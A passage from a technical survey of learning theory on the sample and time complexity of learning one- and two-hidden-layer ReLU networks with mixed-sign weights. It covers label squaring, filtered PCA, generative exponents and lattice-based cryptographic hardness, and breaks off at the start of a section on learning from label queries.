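The CSQ lower bound for mixed signs does not apply to an algorithm that squares the labels before averaging or discards the examples with small labels. In 2020, Chen and colleagues used such operations to learn mixed-sign networks. Their running time grows with d only as d², whatever the number of neurons k, but it includes a factor that is exponential in both k and 1/ε.

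### The squared label

For the eight-neuron network behind the lower bound, the average of y(xxᵀ − I) is zero, but the average of y²(xxᵀ − I) is not. Turning the hidden plane by 45 degrees changes f into −f and leaves y² as it was, so this matrix acts in the same way on every direction of the plane. It is therefore a multiple c of P, the projection onto the plane. Let r be the length of the projected input. Adding up the two diagonal entries that belong to the plane gives

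2c = E[y²(r² − 2)].

The output is r times a function of the angle, and r is independent of the angle. Weighting the examples by y² therefore raises the average of r² from 2 to E[r⁴]/E[r²] = 8/2 = 4. So c equals E[y²], and

E[y²(xxᵀ − I)] = E[y²]·P ≈ 0.117·P.

A learner can read the plane off this matrix.

Something similar holds for every bias-free network, because doubling the input doubles the output. In d dimensions, weighting by y² raises the average of |x|² from d to d + 2, so the trace of the matrix E[y²(xxᵀ − I)] is 2E[y²]. If u is perpendicular to the hidden subspace, u·x is independent of the label, and the matrix maps u to zero. At most k eigenvalues are therefore nonzero, and since they sum to 2E[y²], the largest is at least 2E[y²]/k. Its eigenvector lies in the hidden subspace. Independent mean-zero noise in the labels doesn't change the matrix, because it adds only a constant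 to the average of y² at each input, and xxᵀ − I has average zero.

Suppose that the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most 1. Then |y| is at most the length of the input's projection onto the hidden subspace, so the average of y⁴ is at most (k + 2)E[y²]. We can also assume that the root-mean-square size of f is at least ε, since otherwise predicting zero is good enough. Standard bounds on random matrices then show that about dk³/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, bring the top eigenvector of the estimated matrix close to the hidden subspace. Finding one direction in that subspace therefore takes time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε, even when the output weights have mixed signs.

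### Why the remaining directions are harder

The calculation controls only the sum of the eigenvalues, and some relevant directions can have eigenvalue zero. An example is the four-neuron network

f(x) = |x_1| − (2/π)|x_2|.

The average of y²(x_2² − 1) is zero because its two nonzero parts cancel. The square of the second term contributes 2·(2/π)², and the product of the two terms contributes −2·(2/π)². The matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, about 1.19, in the direction of x_1. But x_2 matters for prediction, since it accounts for about a quarter of the mean square of f.

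For this network, the plain average of y(xxᵀ − I) would show both directions. But the learner doesn't know in advance which label transformation to use, and a transformation that works for one network can fail for another.

The learner could instead keep x_1, subtract the part of f that depends on x_1 alone, and square what is left. This works for the example but not in general. Suppose the remainder G is a thin wedge, like the three-neuron function from the beginning, centred on a line at an angle φ to the x_1 axis. Then

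E[G²(x_2² − 1)] ≈ (4 sin²φ − 1)·E[G²],

which is zero at 30 degrees. The remainder no longer doubles when x_2 alone doubles, so the argument that made the eigenvalues add up to a positive number breaks down.

Chen and colleagues consider a network in which all hidden weight vectors but one lie in a smaller subspace, and the last one sticks out of it by an arbitrarily small amount. No method can find that extra direction from a reasonable number of examples. A proof therefore has to show that the learner finds every direction that matters for prediction, rather than the whole hidden subspace.

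### Keeping only the large labels

For any function ψ, the matrix E[ψ(y)(xxᵀ − I)] maps every vector perpendicular to the hidden subspace to zero. Chen and colleagues set ψ(y) to 1 when |y| exceeds a threshold τ and to 0 otherwise, which discards the examples with small labels. They then look for directions in which the remaining inputs vary more than a Gaussian would. They call this filtered PCA, after principal component analysis, the standard method for finding directions of large variance.

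The threshold τ depends on how steep the network is. Suppose f changes by at most Λ times the distance between two inputs. Since f(0) = 0, if a label is above τ in absolute value, the projection of x onto the hidden subspace must be longer than τ/Λ. If the hidden subspace has k dimensions and τ = Λ√(2k), the squared length of this projection is above 2k on every example that passes the threshold, while its average over all inputs is k. The k eigenvalues on the hidden subspace therefore add up to at least k times the probability of passing, so the largest is at least that probability.

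This probability can be tiny. For the eight-neuron network, Λ is 1.08 and τ is about 2.2. The output is never more than 0.41 times the length of the projected input, so only about one example in 25 million passes. In general, a network of root-mean-square size ρ reaches the value ρ/√k at some input of length 1 in the hidden subspace. In that direction, the output exceeds τ only if the projected input is longer than τ√k/ρ, which happens with probability roughly exp(−k²Λ²/ρ²). For k = 5, Λ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, this is about 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁶. The lower bound that Chen and colleagues prove for the eigenvalue has the same form, with an unspecified constant in the exponent.

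Squaring the label is far cheaper for the first direction. The advantage of the threshold is that it still works for the later ones.

### One direction after another

Suppose the learner has found some directions that span a subspace W of the hidden subspace. Filtering by |y| again may not reveal a new direction, because a label can be large just because the part of x in W is large. Chen and colleagues therefore filter by

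|y − f(x_W)| > τ,

where x_W is the projection of x onto W. The difference is at most Λ times the length of the part of x that lies in the hidden subspace but outside W. An example can pass only if that part is long, so the earlier argument applies to the undiscovered directions. This also covers the wedge at 30 degrees. If y − f(x_W) has root-mean-square size above ε, the matrix has a detectable eigenvector outside W. If not, the directions in W are already enough for prediction, and the search stops.

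The learner can't compute f(x_W) because f is unknown, so it builds the matrix for each network in a fine grid of candidates on W. Even a bad candidate can't produce a direction outside the hidden subspace, because the label and the candidate's output both depend only on the part of x in that subspace, and the matrix therefore maps every vector perpendicular to it to zero. The learner can accept a top eigenvector from any candidate if its eigenvalue is large enough.

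The harder part of the proof is showing that some candidate works. The directions found so far and the best candidate are all slightly wrong, and these errors affect which examples pass the filter. Chen and colleagues prove that if the linear pieces of two functions differ by at most η, the filter gives different results for them with probability at most proportional to η/τ. The linear dependence on η is essential. If each round turned an error of η into √η, keeping the error to 0.01 after ten rounds would require an initial error of 10⁻²⁰⁴⁸. With linear dependence, each round only multiplies the error by a factor.

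To prove this, they write a piecewise-linear function as a maximum of minimums of linear functions. For example,

ReLU(s) − ReLU(t) = max(min(0, −t), min(s, s − t)).

They then turn one function into the other by replacing the linear functions one at a time. Each replacement can change the value at x only within the range between the old and new linear functions' values there, so it is enough to bound the effect for linear functions.

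After at most k rounds, the learner searches a grid of networks on the subspace it has found and returns the best. The same method learns ReLU networks with any number of hidden layers. For one hidden layer, if the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most 1, their bounds give

- d·exp(O(k³/ε²)) examples, and
- about d²·exp(O(k⁵/ε²)) steps.

In these two bounds, ε is the L2 error, as in the paper's detailed analysis, but the paper's introduction uses ε for the squared error. The factor exp(O(k³/ε²)) corresponds to k rounds, each of which can multiply the errors by exp(O(k²/ε²)), the inverse of the smallest detectable eigenvalue.

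### Which algorithm is better where

Diakonikolas and Kane's correlational learner takes (dk/ε)^O(k) examples and time. For fixed k and ε, filtered PCA is better once d is large enough, because its exponent on d does not grow with k. The correlational learner is better when k is fixed and high accuracy is required, because, as Chen, Dou and colleagues point out, filtered PCA is exponential in 1/ε even for constant k.

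Filtered PCA has the advantage only at enormous dimensions. Ignoring constants, it needs fewer examples when the logarithm of d exceeds about k²/ε², and less time when it exceeds about k⁴/ε². With every constant in the exponents set to 1, d must be about 10⁶⁴ before filtered PCA needs fewer examples for three neurons and ε = 0.3, and about 10¹³⁵⁵ for five neurons and ε = 0.1. These bounds are worst-case guarantees, and filtering may do much better on particular networks. Filtered PCA does establish that the d^Ω(k) barrier comes from the restriction to correlations.

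### The generative leap

Networks with few hidden directions belong to a class called multi-index models, in which the label depends on the input only through its projection onto a low-dimensional subspace. In *The Generative Leap*, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) determined how many examples, as a function of d, a learner needs for this class if it may transform the labels in any way. Their result applies when the model stays fixed and d grows.

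With one hidden direction w, the relevant number is the generative exponent. It is the smallest degree m ≥ 1 for which the average of the Hermite polynomial h_m(w·x), given the label, is not always zero. Equivalently, it is the smallest m ≥ 1 for which some function of the label correlates with h_m(w·x). The information exponent, which governs correlational algorithms, is the smallest m ≥ 1 for which the label itself correlates with h_m(w·x).

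The information exponent can be much larger than the generative exponent. If the label is h_m(w·x), the information exponent is m, but the generative exponent is 1 for odd m and 2 for even m. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* that a label of t²·exp(−t²), with t = w·x, has generative exponent 4.

With several hidden directions, the learner can proceed in steps. Damian and colleagues define these steps as follows.

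1. Find the smallest degree at which the Hermite tensor of x has a nonzero average given the label, and collect the hidden directions that appear in it.
2. Add the input's components along these directions to the label, so that later averages can depend on them too.
3. Repeat with the remaining directions until none are left.

The generative leap exponent k* is the largest degree needed in any step. For the eight-neuron network it is 2. The network's output is the same at x and −x, so degree 1 provides no information about the plane, but the whole plane can be recovered from the squared label at degree 2. The planar networks with more neurons also have exponent 2, although their first nonzero moment is of order k/2.

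Damian and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match in d. Their algorithm recovers the hidden subspace to accuracy ε from

C·(d^(k*/2)/ε + d/ε²)

examples, where C depends on the model but not on d. It does not have to choose a transformation. For degree 2, it averages the matrices

(x_ix_iᵀ − I)(x_jx_jᵀ − I)·K(y_i, y_j)

over all pairs of different examples, where K is a similarity measure that is largest when the two labels agree. This amounts to trying infinitely many transformations at once. Each contributes the product of its average matrix with itself, which has no negative eigenvalues, so different transformations can't cancel each other. In later steps, K also compares the components of x_i and x_j along the directions already found.

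The lower bound applies to low-degree polynomial tests. Such a test uses a polynomial of the whole data set, here of degree up to about (log d)², to distinguish the true data from data in which the undiscovered directions have no effect on the label. Every such test fails with fewer than about d^(k*/2) examples. Many researchers take this as evidence that no noise-tolerant polynomial-time algorithm can succeed with so few examples, but it is not a proof.

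For continuous piecewise-linear functions, k* is at most 2. These functions include every ReLU network, with any number of layers and with or without biases, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough for a fixed network. Biases make the bound on k* harder to prove, because doubling the input no longer doubles the output. For example, three biased ReLUs can form a narrow hat-shaped bump near t = 1, for which the average of y²(t² − 1) is almost zero. Damian and colleagues instead use the fact that a polynomial times the Gaussian density is an analytic function.

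Some other functions do have large exponents. When the label is the product of the signs of r hidden coordinates, k* is r, and transforming the labels doesn't help because they are always 1 or −1. Damian and colleagues also show that applying a generic linear map to the hidden coordinates of any non-constant noiseless model makes k* at most 2.

An exponent of 2 says nothing about the constant C. Their example is the label

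z_1² + … + z_(r−1)² + sign(z_1z_2⋯z_r),

where the z_i are perpendicular hidden coordinates. The first step finds the span of the first r − 1 directions from about rd examples. But the sum of squares looks the same after any rotation within that span, and the learner needs the correct rotation to make use of the sign. Damian and colleagues conjecture that this takes about d·exp(r) examples. For ReLU networks, C can also be arbitrarily large when neurons nearly cancel.

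### Conditioning on what the learner already knows

Two further papers from 2025 keep track of the other parameters and aim at prediction instead of recovering every direction. *Robust Learning of Multi-index Models via Iterative Subspace Approximation* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) treats labels with finitely many values, and *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models* extends the approach to real-valued labels.

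The real-valued algorithm divides the subspace it has found so far into small cubes and the range of the label into short intervals. For each cube and interval, it fits a low-degree polynomial that predicts, from the remaining coordinates of x, whether the label falls in the interval. It then builds one matrix from the directions in which these polynomials vary and adds the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues to its subspace. When it finds no more such eigenvectors, it uses the average label in each cube as its prediction for points in that cube.

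This replaces the grid of candidate networks in filtered PCA. Within a small cube, f(x_W) is nearly constant, so the condition |y − f(x_W)| > τ amounts to restricting the label y to certain intervals, and the learner doesn't have to guess f.

The algorithm's complexity depends on a degree m. For every subspace V, either some function of x_V alone must predict well enough, or some polynomial of degree at most m in the remaining hidden directions must have a nonzero average given x_V and the label. This condition must hold even after an adversary slightly alters the labels. The algorithm then uses d^O(m) examples, times a factor that does not depend on d. If the condition fails at degree m, general statistical query algorithms have complexity d^Ω(m). For one hidden direction, m is essentially the generative exponent.

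For bias-free ReLU networks, m = 2 is enough. If r is the dimension of the hidden subspace, L is the steepness of the network after scaling it to root-mean-square size 1, and ε is the L2 error on that scale, the algorithm uses

d²·2^O(r³L²/ε⁴)

examples and polynomial time in that number. (The paper's own ε bounds the squared error, so its exponent has ε² in place of ε⁴.) The number of neurons doesn't appear in this bound, whereas filtered PCA is exponential in it. For the planar networks, r is 2 and L is about 0.39k, so learning to a constant relative error takes d²·2^O(k²) examples, whereas the power of d in the CSQ bound grows with k.

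Label noise can make the complexity grow as a high power of d again. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues study classifiers that assign x to one of K classes by taking the largest of K linear functions. If each label changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the true class, statistical query algorithms need complexity d^Ω(K) to get within a small margin of the best possible error, where the margin is polynomial in 1/K. If a constant multiple of the best error is acceptable, the power of d does not grow with K.

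### Gradient descent on reused examples

Gradient descent on the squared loss makes only correlational queries if it uses accurate averages over fresh examples. In practice, training reuses the same examples many times, which can transform the labels without changing the loss function.

Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, explain the effect with a single neuron σ(w·x) that starts at w = 0 and takes two steps on the same example. Leaving out the part of the gradient that doesn't involve the label, the first step moves w to η·σ'(0)·y·x, where η is the step size. The second step then adds

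η·y·σ'(η·σ'(0)·|x|²·y)·x.

Since |x|² is about d, a step size of about 1/d makes the argument of σ' comparable to y, so the second update contains a nonlinear function of the label. If the second step used a fresh example, w·x would be close to zero and the update would not contain this nonlinear function.

For one hidden direction with generative exponent p, Lee and colleagues prove that a variant of stochastic gradient descent with reused examples needs about d^(p−1) examples, or about d if p is 1. Polynomial targets therefore need about d examples. In their experiment, a network with 1,024 ReLUs trained on the same batch throughout learned the target He_3(w·x) from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. With fresh examples at every step, it did not find the direction even with on the order of d² examples. Chen, Wu and colleagues reduced the requirement to about d^(p/2) for p ≥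 2, which matches the lower bound for all statistical query algorithms up to logarithmic factors.

Results for several hidden directions need more assumptions. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) essentially requires one function of the label whose second-order average reveals the entire hidden subspace. Squaring works for the eight-neuron network, but not for |x_1| − (2/π)|x_2|.

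### Is a fully polynomial algorithm possible?

No known algorithm learns mixed-sign networks in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε together. In October 2026, Diakonikolas and colleagues listed the question as open for bias-free networks, and no later paper appears to have settled it.

Transforming the labels makes the power of d independent of k, and squaring them makes it possible to find a first direction in polynomial time. Two steps still take exponential time. The first is finding all the other important directions, which nobody knows how to do without relying on extremely rare examples or very fine partitions. The second is fitting a mixed-sign network inside the hidden subspace once it has been found, which the algorithms in this section do by exhaustive search or by dividing the subspace into cubes. Cryptographic hardness results exist for wide networks with biases and slightly noisy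 labels, but they leave open the case of exact labels and no biases.

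## Cryptographic evidence that wide networks with noisy labels are hard

The CSQ lower bound does not cover algorithms that transform the labels before averaging. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a lower bound for mixed signs that covers every polynomial-time algorithm. Their bound relies on an unproven cryptographic assumption and applies to wide networks with biases and slightly noisy labels.

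### What a reduction shows

The proof is a reduction that turns any polynomial-time learner for these networks into an efficient algorithm for a certain lattice problem. Cryptographers believe that no such algorithm exists, and encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers rely on this belief. If the belief is right, the learner cannot exist either. Nobody has proved that the lattice problem is hard, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

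A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of n linearly independent vectors. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate a square grid. The vectors (100, 99) and (101, 100) generate the same grid, but it is much harder to see from them that it contains vectors of length 1. An instance of the gap shortest vector problem (GapSVP) consists of a lattice and a length t. The shortest nonzero vector is either shorter than t or at least αt long, and the task is to decide which. This is easy in two dimensions, but in n dimensions the standard polynomial-time method is still the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm (LLL) of 1982, which works only when the gap α is exponential in n.

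The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a quantum one, solves GapSVP when α is polynomial in n. GapSVP has been proved NP-hard only for somewhat smaller gaps, so as far as anyone knows, the assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP.

### Detecting a hidden wave

Lattices enter learning theory through Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. Each example consists of a Gaussian input x and the number

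z = γ w·x + ξ mod 1,

where w is a random unit vector, γ is the frequency and ξ is a small independent Gaussian error. "Mod 1" discards the whole-number part, so z goes through a full cycle whenever w·x increases by 1/γ. The task is to distinguish such pairs from pairs in which z is uniform and independent of x. An algorithm succeeds if it beats random guessing by at least an inverse polynomial in d.

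Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved that CLWE is hard if GapSVP with polynomial gaps is hard for quantum computers. Their proof requires γ to be at least 2√d and allows ξ to have any inverse-polynomial standard deviation. CLWE is then hard for typical directions w, because an algorithm that works only for random w would already give a GapSVP algorithm that works for every lattice.

*On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) studies the labels cos(2πγ w·x) with an error of at most β. When β is below a small constant, an exhaustive search over a grid of directions can find w from only about d·log(γ/β) examples, but it takes time exponential in d.

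Averaging does not help, because a fast wave almost cancels against any slowly varying function. For instance,

E[sin(2πγ w·x)·x] = 2πγ·exp(−2π²γ²)·w.

With d = 10,000 and γ = 2√d = 200, the factor in front of w is about 10^(−342,902). Transforming the labels doesn't make it much larger, because any function of the wave's value repeats at least as often as the wave. The methods of the previous section therefore fail on these labels even without noise.

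### The theorem for one hidden layer

Li and colleagues consider networks with mixed signs and biases whose number of neurons k grows faster than √(d log d). The inputs are Gaussian, and each label is f(x) plus independent Gaussian noise whose standard deviation σ can be any inverse polynomial in d. Under the GapSVP assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all these networks, even if it is allowed to output any function as its predictor.

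The theorem rules out even weak learning, where the predictor only has to beat the best constant prediction's mean squared error by an inverse polynomial. In the proof, f has variance 1/48, so the best constant prediction has a mean squared error of about 0.0208. No polynomial-time algorithm can reliably improve on this by even d^(−10), and the same holds for any other fixed exponent.

Diakonikolas and Kane's (dk/ε)^(O(k)) algorithm tolerates noise, but it is not a counterexample because it takes superpolynomial time at these widths and assumes that the biases are zero.

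### Turning CLWE examples into noisy labels

Let φ be the triangle wave that repeats with period 1, has slope 1 or −1 everywhere, and moves between −1/4 and 1/4. For every CLWE example, compute φ(z). Since φ has period 1, discarding the whole-number part makes no difference, and

φ(z) = φ(γ w·x + ξ).

This differs from φ(γ w·x) by at most |ξ|. The error is ξ where the wave rises and −ξ where it falls. At a peak, the error lowers the label whatever the sign of ξ.

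Song and colleagues used this step for cosines and other periodic functions, and concluded that learning them is hard if the labels contain small adversarial errors. Such errors may depend on x in any way, so the result did not rule out learners that handle only independent random noise. The adversarial errors, rather than the network, may have made the problem hard.

Li and colleagues removed this possibility by adding fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ far above that of ξ. If two normal distributions have standard deviation σ and means |ξ| apart, the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most |ξ|/(2σ). This bound averages about 0.4s/σ if ξ has standard deviation s. For m examples together, the difference is at most 0.4ms/σ, which is 0.004 for a million examples with σ = 0.01 and s = 10⁻¹⁰. The learner therefore behaves almost exactly as it would if the labels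 were φ(γ w·x) plus independent Gaussian noise. The proof can choose s after fixing the number of examples, because CLWE is hard for every inverse-polynomial s.

The remaining step is to decide whether the original data came from CLWE. The procedure runs the learner on m of the converted examples to obtain a predictor h, then measures the squared error of h on fresh converted examples and on artificial examples with uniform z. If the data came from CLWE, h is noticeably more accurate on the converted examples than on the artificial ones. If z was uniform in the original data, the two errors differ only by random fluctuations. Detecting an improvement of size η takes somewhat more than 1/η² examples, so an inverse-polynomial improvement is enough.

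### Writing the wave as a ReLU network

A finite ReLU network can oscillate only on a bounded interval, but a Gaussian input rarely falls far from the origin. Li and colleagues write the triangle wave in t = γ w·x exactly as a sum of ReLUs on the interval from −R to R, where R is a whole number. One neuron starts the wave at −R with slope 1. At each peak, a neuron with output weight −2 changes the slope from 1 to −1, and at each trough a neuron with output weight 2 changes it back. A last neuron with output weight −1 makes the function flat from R onwards. Each of the 2R periods has two kinks, so the network has 4R + 2 neurons, including the first and last.

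For d = 10,000, γ = 200 and w·x between −5 and 5, t runs from −1,000 to 1,000. The network has 4,000 kinks inside the interval and 4,002 neurons. About one Gaussian input in 1.7 million falls outside the interval, where the network outputs zero instead of the wave. Extending the range of w·x to ±6 reduces this to one in 500 million and takes 4,802 neurons. The general theorem requires this probability to fall faster than any inverse polynomial in d, so the range of w·x must grow slightly faster than √(log d). Since γ = 2√d, the network's width must then grow slightly faster than √(d log d).

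Song and colleagues approximated periodic functions with ReLU networks and counted the approximation error as part of the adversarial noise. Gaussian label noise could be too small to mask this error, which an exact formula avoids.

All 4,002 neurons share the hidden weight vector w and differ only in their biases and output weights, so the hidden subspace has one dimension. The only difficulty is finding it. The construction fails without biases, since parallel bias-free neurons add up to a function with a single kink at zero. It also fails with positive output weights, because a positive sum of ReLUs in t is convex and cannot oscillate.

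Moderate biases suffice, and in the example they lie between −5 and 5 when w has length one. On the same scale, the absolute values of the output weights sum to about 1.6 million, and the root-mean-square size of f is 0.144. Rescaling the output weights so that this sum is 1 reduces the size of f to 9 × 10⁻⁸. In general, the rescaled size shrinks like 1/d, up to logarithmic factors, so the required accuracy ε is still an inverse polynomial in d. The theorem therefore excludes a fully polynomial learner for networks with mixed signs, biases and noisy labels.

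### Why lattice algorithms succeed when the noise is tiny

If the labels are almost exact, LLL itself can recover the hidden direction. Song and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for the labels cos(2πγ w·x) that uses only d + 1 examples. The inverse cosine of label i, divided by 2π, is the distance u_i from γ w·x_i to the nearest integer. Hence

γ w·x_i = s_i u_i + K_i,

where the sign s_i and the integer K_i are unknown. If the learner knew them, it could find w by solving linear equations.

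The d + 1 inputs are vectors in d dimensions, so the learner can compute coefficients λ_i, not all zero, for which the sum of all λ_i x_i is zero. Multiplying the equation for example i by λ_i and adding over i gives

Σ s_i (λ_i u_i) + Σ K_i λ_i = 0.

The learner knows the 2d + 2 numbers λ_i u_i and λ_i. The unknown signs and integers are the coefficients of an integer relation among them. Such a relation corresponds to a short vector in a suitable lattice, which LLL can find.

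LLL may return a relation whose coefficients are larger than necessary by a factor of about 2^(d+1). There are roughly 2^(2(d+1)²) candidates of that size, and a wrong one satisfies the equation to N binary digits by chance with probability about 2^(−N). By this rough count, the learner needs more than 2(d+1)² correct binary digits to exclude all the wrong ones. The proof uses on the order of d³ digits and tolerates errors up to exp(−(d log d)³). For d = 10, that bound requires labels accurate to about 5,300 decimal places, whereas inverse-polynomial noise leaves only the first few digits correct.

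The triangle wave φ satisfies cos(4πφ(t)) = cos(4πt), so a learner with exact labels can convert the hard networks of Li and colleagues into cosines of frequency 2γ and apply this algorithm. These networks are therefore easy to learn without noise, and a proof of noise-free hardness would have to use different ones.

Li and colleagues also study noise between these extremes. For σ = 2^(−d^η) with η below 1/2, a polynomial-time learner would solve GapSVP in dimension n of order d^(1−η) with a gap of 2^(O(n^δ)), where δ = η/(1−η). At η = 1/3, for example, the gap is 2^(O(√n)), and solving GapSVP with such a gap would be a major breakthrough. At η = 1/2, δ reaches 1 and LLL already solves GapSVP with gaps of that size, so the reduction gives no evidence of hardness. The complexity is open for noise between about 2^(−√d) and the far smaller errors that the lattice algorithm provably tolerates.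 Li and colleagues argue that an algorithm that works only for such tiny noise would have little practical value, since real data always contain more.

### How narrow the hard networks can be

The assumption that Li and colleagues use for width √(d log d) also makes networks of width d^δ hard to learn for every fixed δ > 0, although they do not state this consequence. Suppose that the network depends only on the first n of d = n^C coordinates, for a large enough constant C. Its width is about √(n log n), which is d^(1/(2C)) up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm polynomial in d is also polynomial in n, so it still cannot learn these networks. For instance, a wave of frequency 20 in 100 coordinates takes 402 neurons on the range from −5 to 5, and the input can have a million coordinates.

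Smaller widths require a stronger assumption. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, derive the hardness of CLWE from Learning With Errors (LWE), an older problem with integer data. In LWE, the input a is a random list of ℓ integers modulo q, and the label is a·s + e modulo q, where s is a secret list and e is a small error. They first replace s with a longer list of d entries, only r of which are nonzero. This works if the sparse list is random enough, which requires r·log(d/r) to be well above ℓ·log q. The resulting CLWE problem has frequency O(√(r log d)), and its noise is of order √r/q times the size of e.

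If solving LWE takes time nearly exponential in ℓ, then ℓ only has to be slightly larger than log d for that time to be superpolynomial in d. With q polynomial in ℓ, Gupte and colleagues reach a frequency of (log d)^(1/2+δ), up to a factor of log log d. But the resulting CLWE noise is an inverse power of log d, which is much too large for the argument of Li and colleagues. Their added noise can mask the irregular error only if the CLWE noise is well below σ/m, so q has to be polynomial in d.

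A larger q makes LWE easier. For small errors e, the known lattice attacks take roughly 2^(ℓ/log q) steps. When log q is proportional to log d, this is superpolynomial in d only if ℓ exceeds (log d)². The number r of nonzero entries must also exceed about (log d)², and the frequency is slightly above (log d)^(3/2). The network's width is larger than the frequency by a factor of about √(log d), so it is about (log d)^(2+δ). This width is inferred from the parameters of the two papers and assumes that nobody finds much faster attacks on LWE with such a large modulus.

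| Assumed to be hard | Frequency γ | Width of the hard networks |
|---|---|---|
| GapSVP with polynomial gaps | 2√d | just above √(d log d) |
| GapSVP with polynomial gaps, unused coordinates added | d^δ | d^δ |
| LWE with q polynomial in d and ℓ slightly above (log d)² | (log d)^(3/2+δ) | (log d)^(2+δ) |

Here δ is any positive constant. The method cannot work for frequencies γ below order √(log d), because exp(−2π²γ²) is then at least an inverse polynomial in d, and a learner can find w by averaging the label times x.

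### Two hidden layers and exact labels

In a network with two hidden layers, the outputs of the first set of neurons are the inputs of a second set. The hardness of learning such networks does not depend on label noise. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) starts from Learning With Rounding (LWR). In LWR, the input x is a random list of integers modulo q, and the label is w·x modulo q, rounded to one of p levels, with p smaller than q. Rounding replaces noise by removing the digits that a lattice algorithm would need, but the label is still an exact function of x.

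To obtain Gaussian inputs, they divide the real line into q intervals that are equally likely under the normal distribution. For each coordinate x_j, they draw a normal variable z_j conditioned on lying in interval number x_j. The vector z is exactly Gaussian, and a network can recover x by checking which interval each z_j lies in. But a ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot jump from one integer to the next at an interval boundary. It needs a steep ramp there, where it computes a meaningless value between two integers.

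Daniely and Vardi had solved this problem in 2021. They subtract a penalty that is zero away from the ramps and at least 1 on them, and apply a final ReLU:

new label = ReLU(f(x) − penalty(z)).

Since f is at most 1, the new label is zero whenever a coordinate lies on a ramp, so the meaningless values do not matter. Anyone who has f(x) and z can compute the new label without knowing f or adding noise. However, rounding the inputs adds one hidden layer and the final ReLU adds another. Daniely and Vardi therefore started from a function with one hidden layer, which is hard under an assumption about pseudorandom generators, and ended up with three hidden layers.

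Chen, Gollakota and colleagues need one fewer layer because the LWR label depends only on the integer w·x, which has polynomially many possible values. For each value, a group of second-layer neurons responds only when w·x equals it and also switches off the output on most ramps. The groups are slightly larger than polynomial, so the proof assumes that LWR is hard even for quasi-polynomial-time algorithms.

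They also prove, without any cryptographic assumption, that general statistical query algorithms cannot learn these networks efficiently. Vempala and Wilmes had identified an obstacle to such results. If any two functions in a finite family differ on almost every input, a single exact example determines the function. Each query can then return one binary digit of the function's number in a list, so about log₂ N queries identify one of N functions, because the model does not count the computation inside a query. This obstacle applies to the planar networks used for the CSQ bound, but not to the two-layer networks, since any two of them agree on a substantial share of the inputs.

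The hardness of LWR is less well supported than that of LWE when q is polynomial, because the known reductions from LWE require q to grow with the number of examples, and a learner may request any polynomial number. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) avoids this limitation with a different rounding rule. For one fixed choice of parameters, its labels look random in any polynomial number of examples, assuming that worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. The main theorems, which are verified in the proof assistant Lean, imply that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn from exact labels, but for inputs that are uniform on a finite grid instead of Gaussian.

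### What blocks the proof for one hidden layer

Networks with one hidden layer can also be hard to learn from exact labels when the inputs are discrete. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues prove this for uniformly random bits, again assuming that LWR is hard. With Gaussian inputs, their construction uses the first layer to turn each coordinate into an integer before the network forms the sum w·x. A network with one hidden layer has no earlier layer to do this, so every neuron receives a weighted sum of the raw Gaussian coordinates.

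CLWE avoids the conversion because its inputs are already Gaussian, but exact labels reveal too many digits of the position within the cycle. Replacing the triangle wave with a square wave, which takes only two values, does not hide these digits if all the weights are polynomial in d. A ReLU network again needs ramps between the two values, and with such weights an inverse-polynomial share of the examples lies on the ramps. The label of each such example gives the position exactly, up to a sign. A learner can keep these examples and discard the rest, which leaves it with the kind of data that lattice algorithms exploit.

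Ramps steeper than any polynomial in d would solve this problem, because a learner with polynomially many examples would almost never see an example that lands on a ramp. Noise-free hardness would then follow from CLWE with noise smaller than any inverse polynomial, since such noise rarely changes which of its two values the square wave takes. But the output weights would also be larger than any polynomial, and rescaling them so that their absolute values sum to 1 would make the network's output smaller than any inverse polynomial. The target error ε would have to be just as small, so a running time polynomial in 1/ε would be superpolynomial in d, and this version would not rule out a fully polynomial learner.

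In October 2026, Diakonikolas and colleagues listed cryptographic hardness with noise-free labels only for networks with two hidden layers. For one hidden layer, they cited Li and colleagues' result for noisy labels. No later paper appears to prove hardness for one hidden layer with noise-free labels, Gaussian inputs and polynomial weights.

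## Learning when the algorithm may choose its inputs

The hardness results so far apply to learners that receive random inputs. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, let the learner choose any input and receive the network's exact output, but still measure its error over Gaussian inputs. With this change, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn every one-hidden-layer ReLU network, including those with biases or output weights of mixed sign.

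We call such a request a label query. It differs from the statistical queries of earlier sections, which return averages over random inputs. Label queries are realistic when a company puts a trained network online and lets users send it any input. Security researchers use the term "model extraction attack" for an attempt to reconstruct the network from its outputs.

### Kinks along a line

Choose a point x_0 and a direction v, and follow the output f(x_0 + tv) as t varies. Neuron i contributes

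a_i ReLU(w_i·x_0 + b_i + t(w_i·v)),

which has a single kink, at t = −(w_i·x_0 + b_i)/(w_i·v). Along the line, the network is therefore piecewise linear with at most k kinks. If only neuron i switches on or off at a kink, the gradient of f changes there by a_iw_i or −a_iw_i. The learner can measure the gradient on either side with d + 1 queries, one at a point and one after a small step in each coordinate.

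For example, take the network

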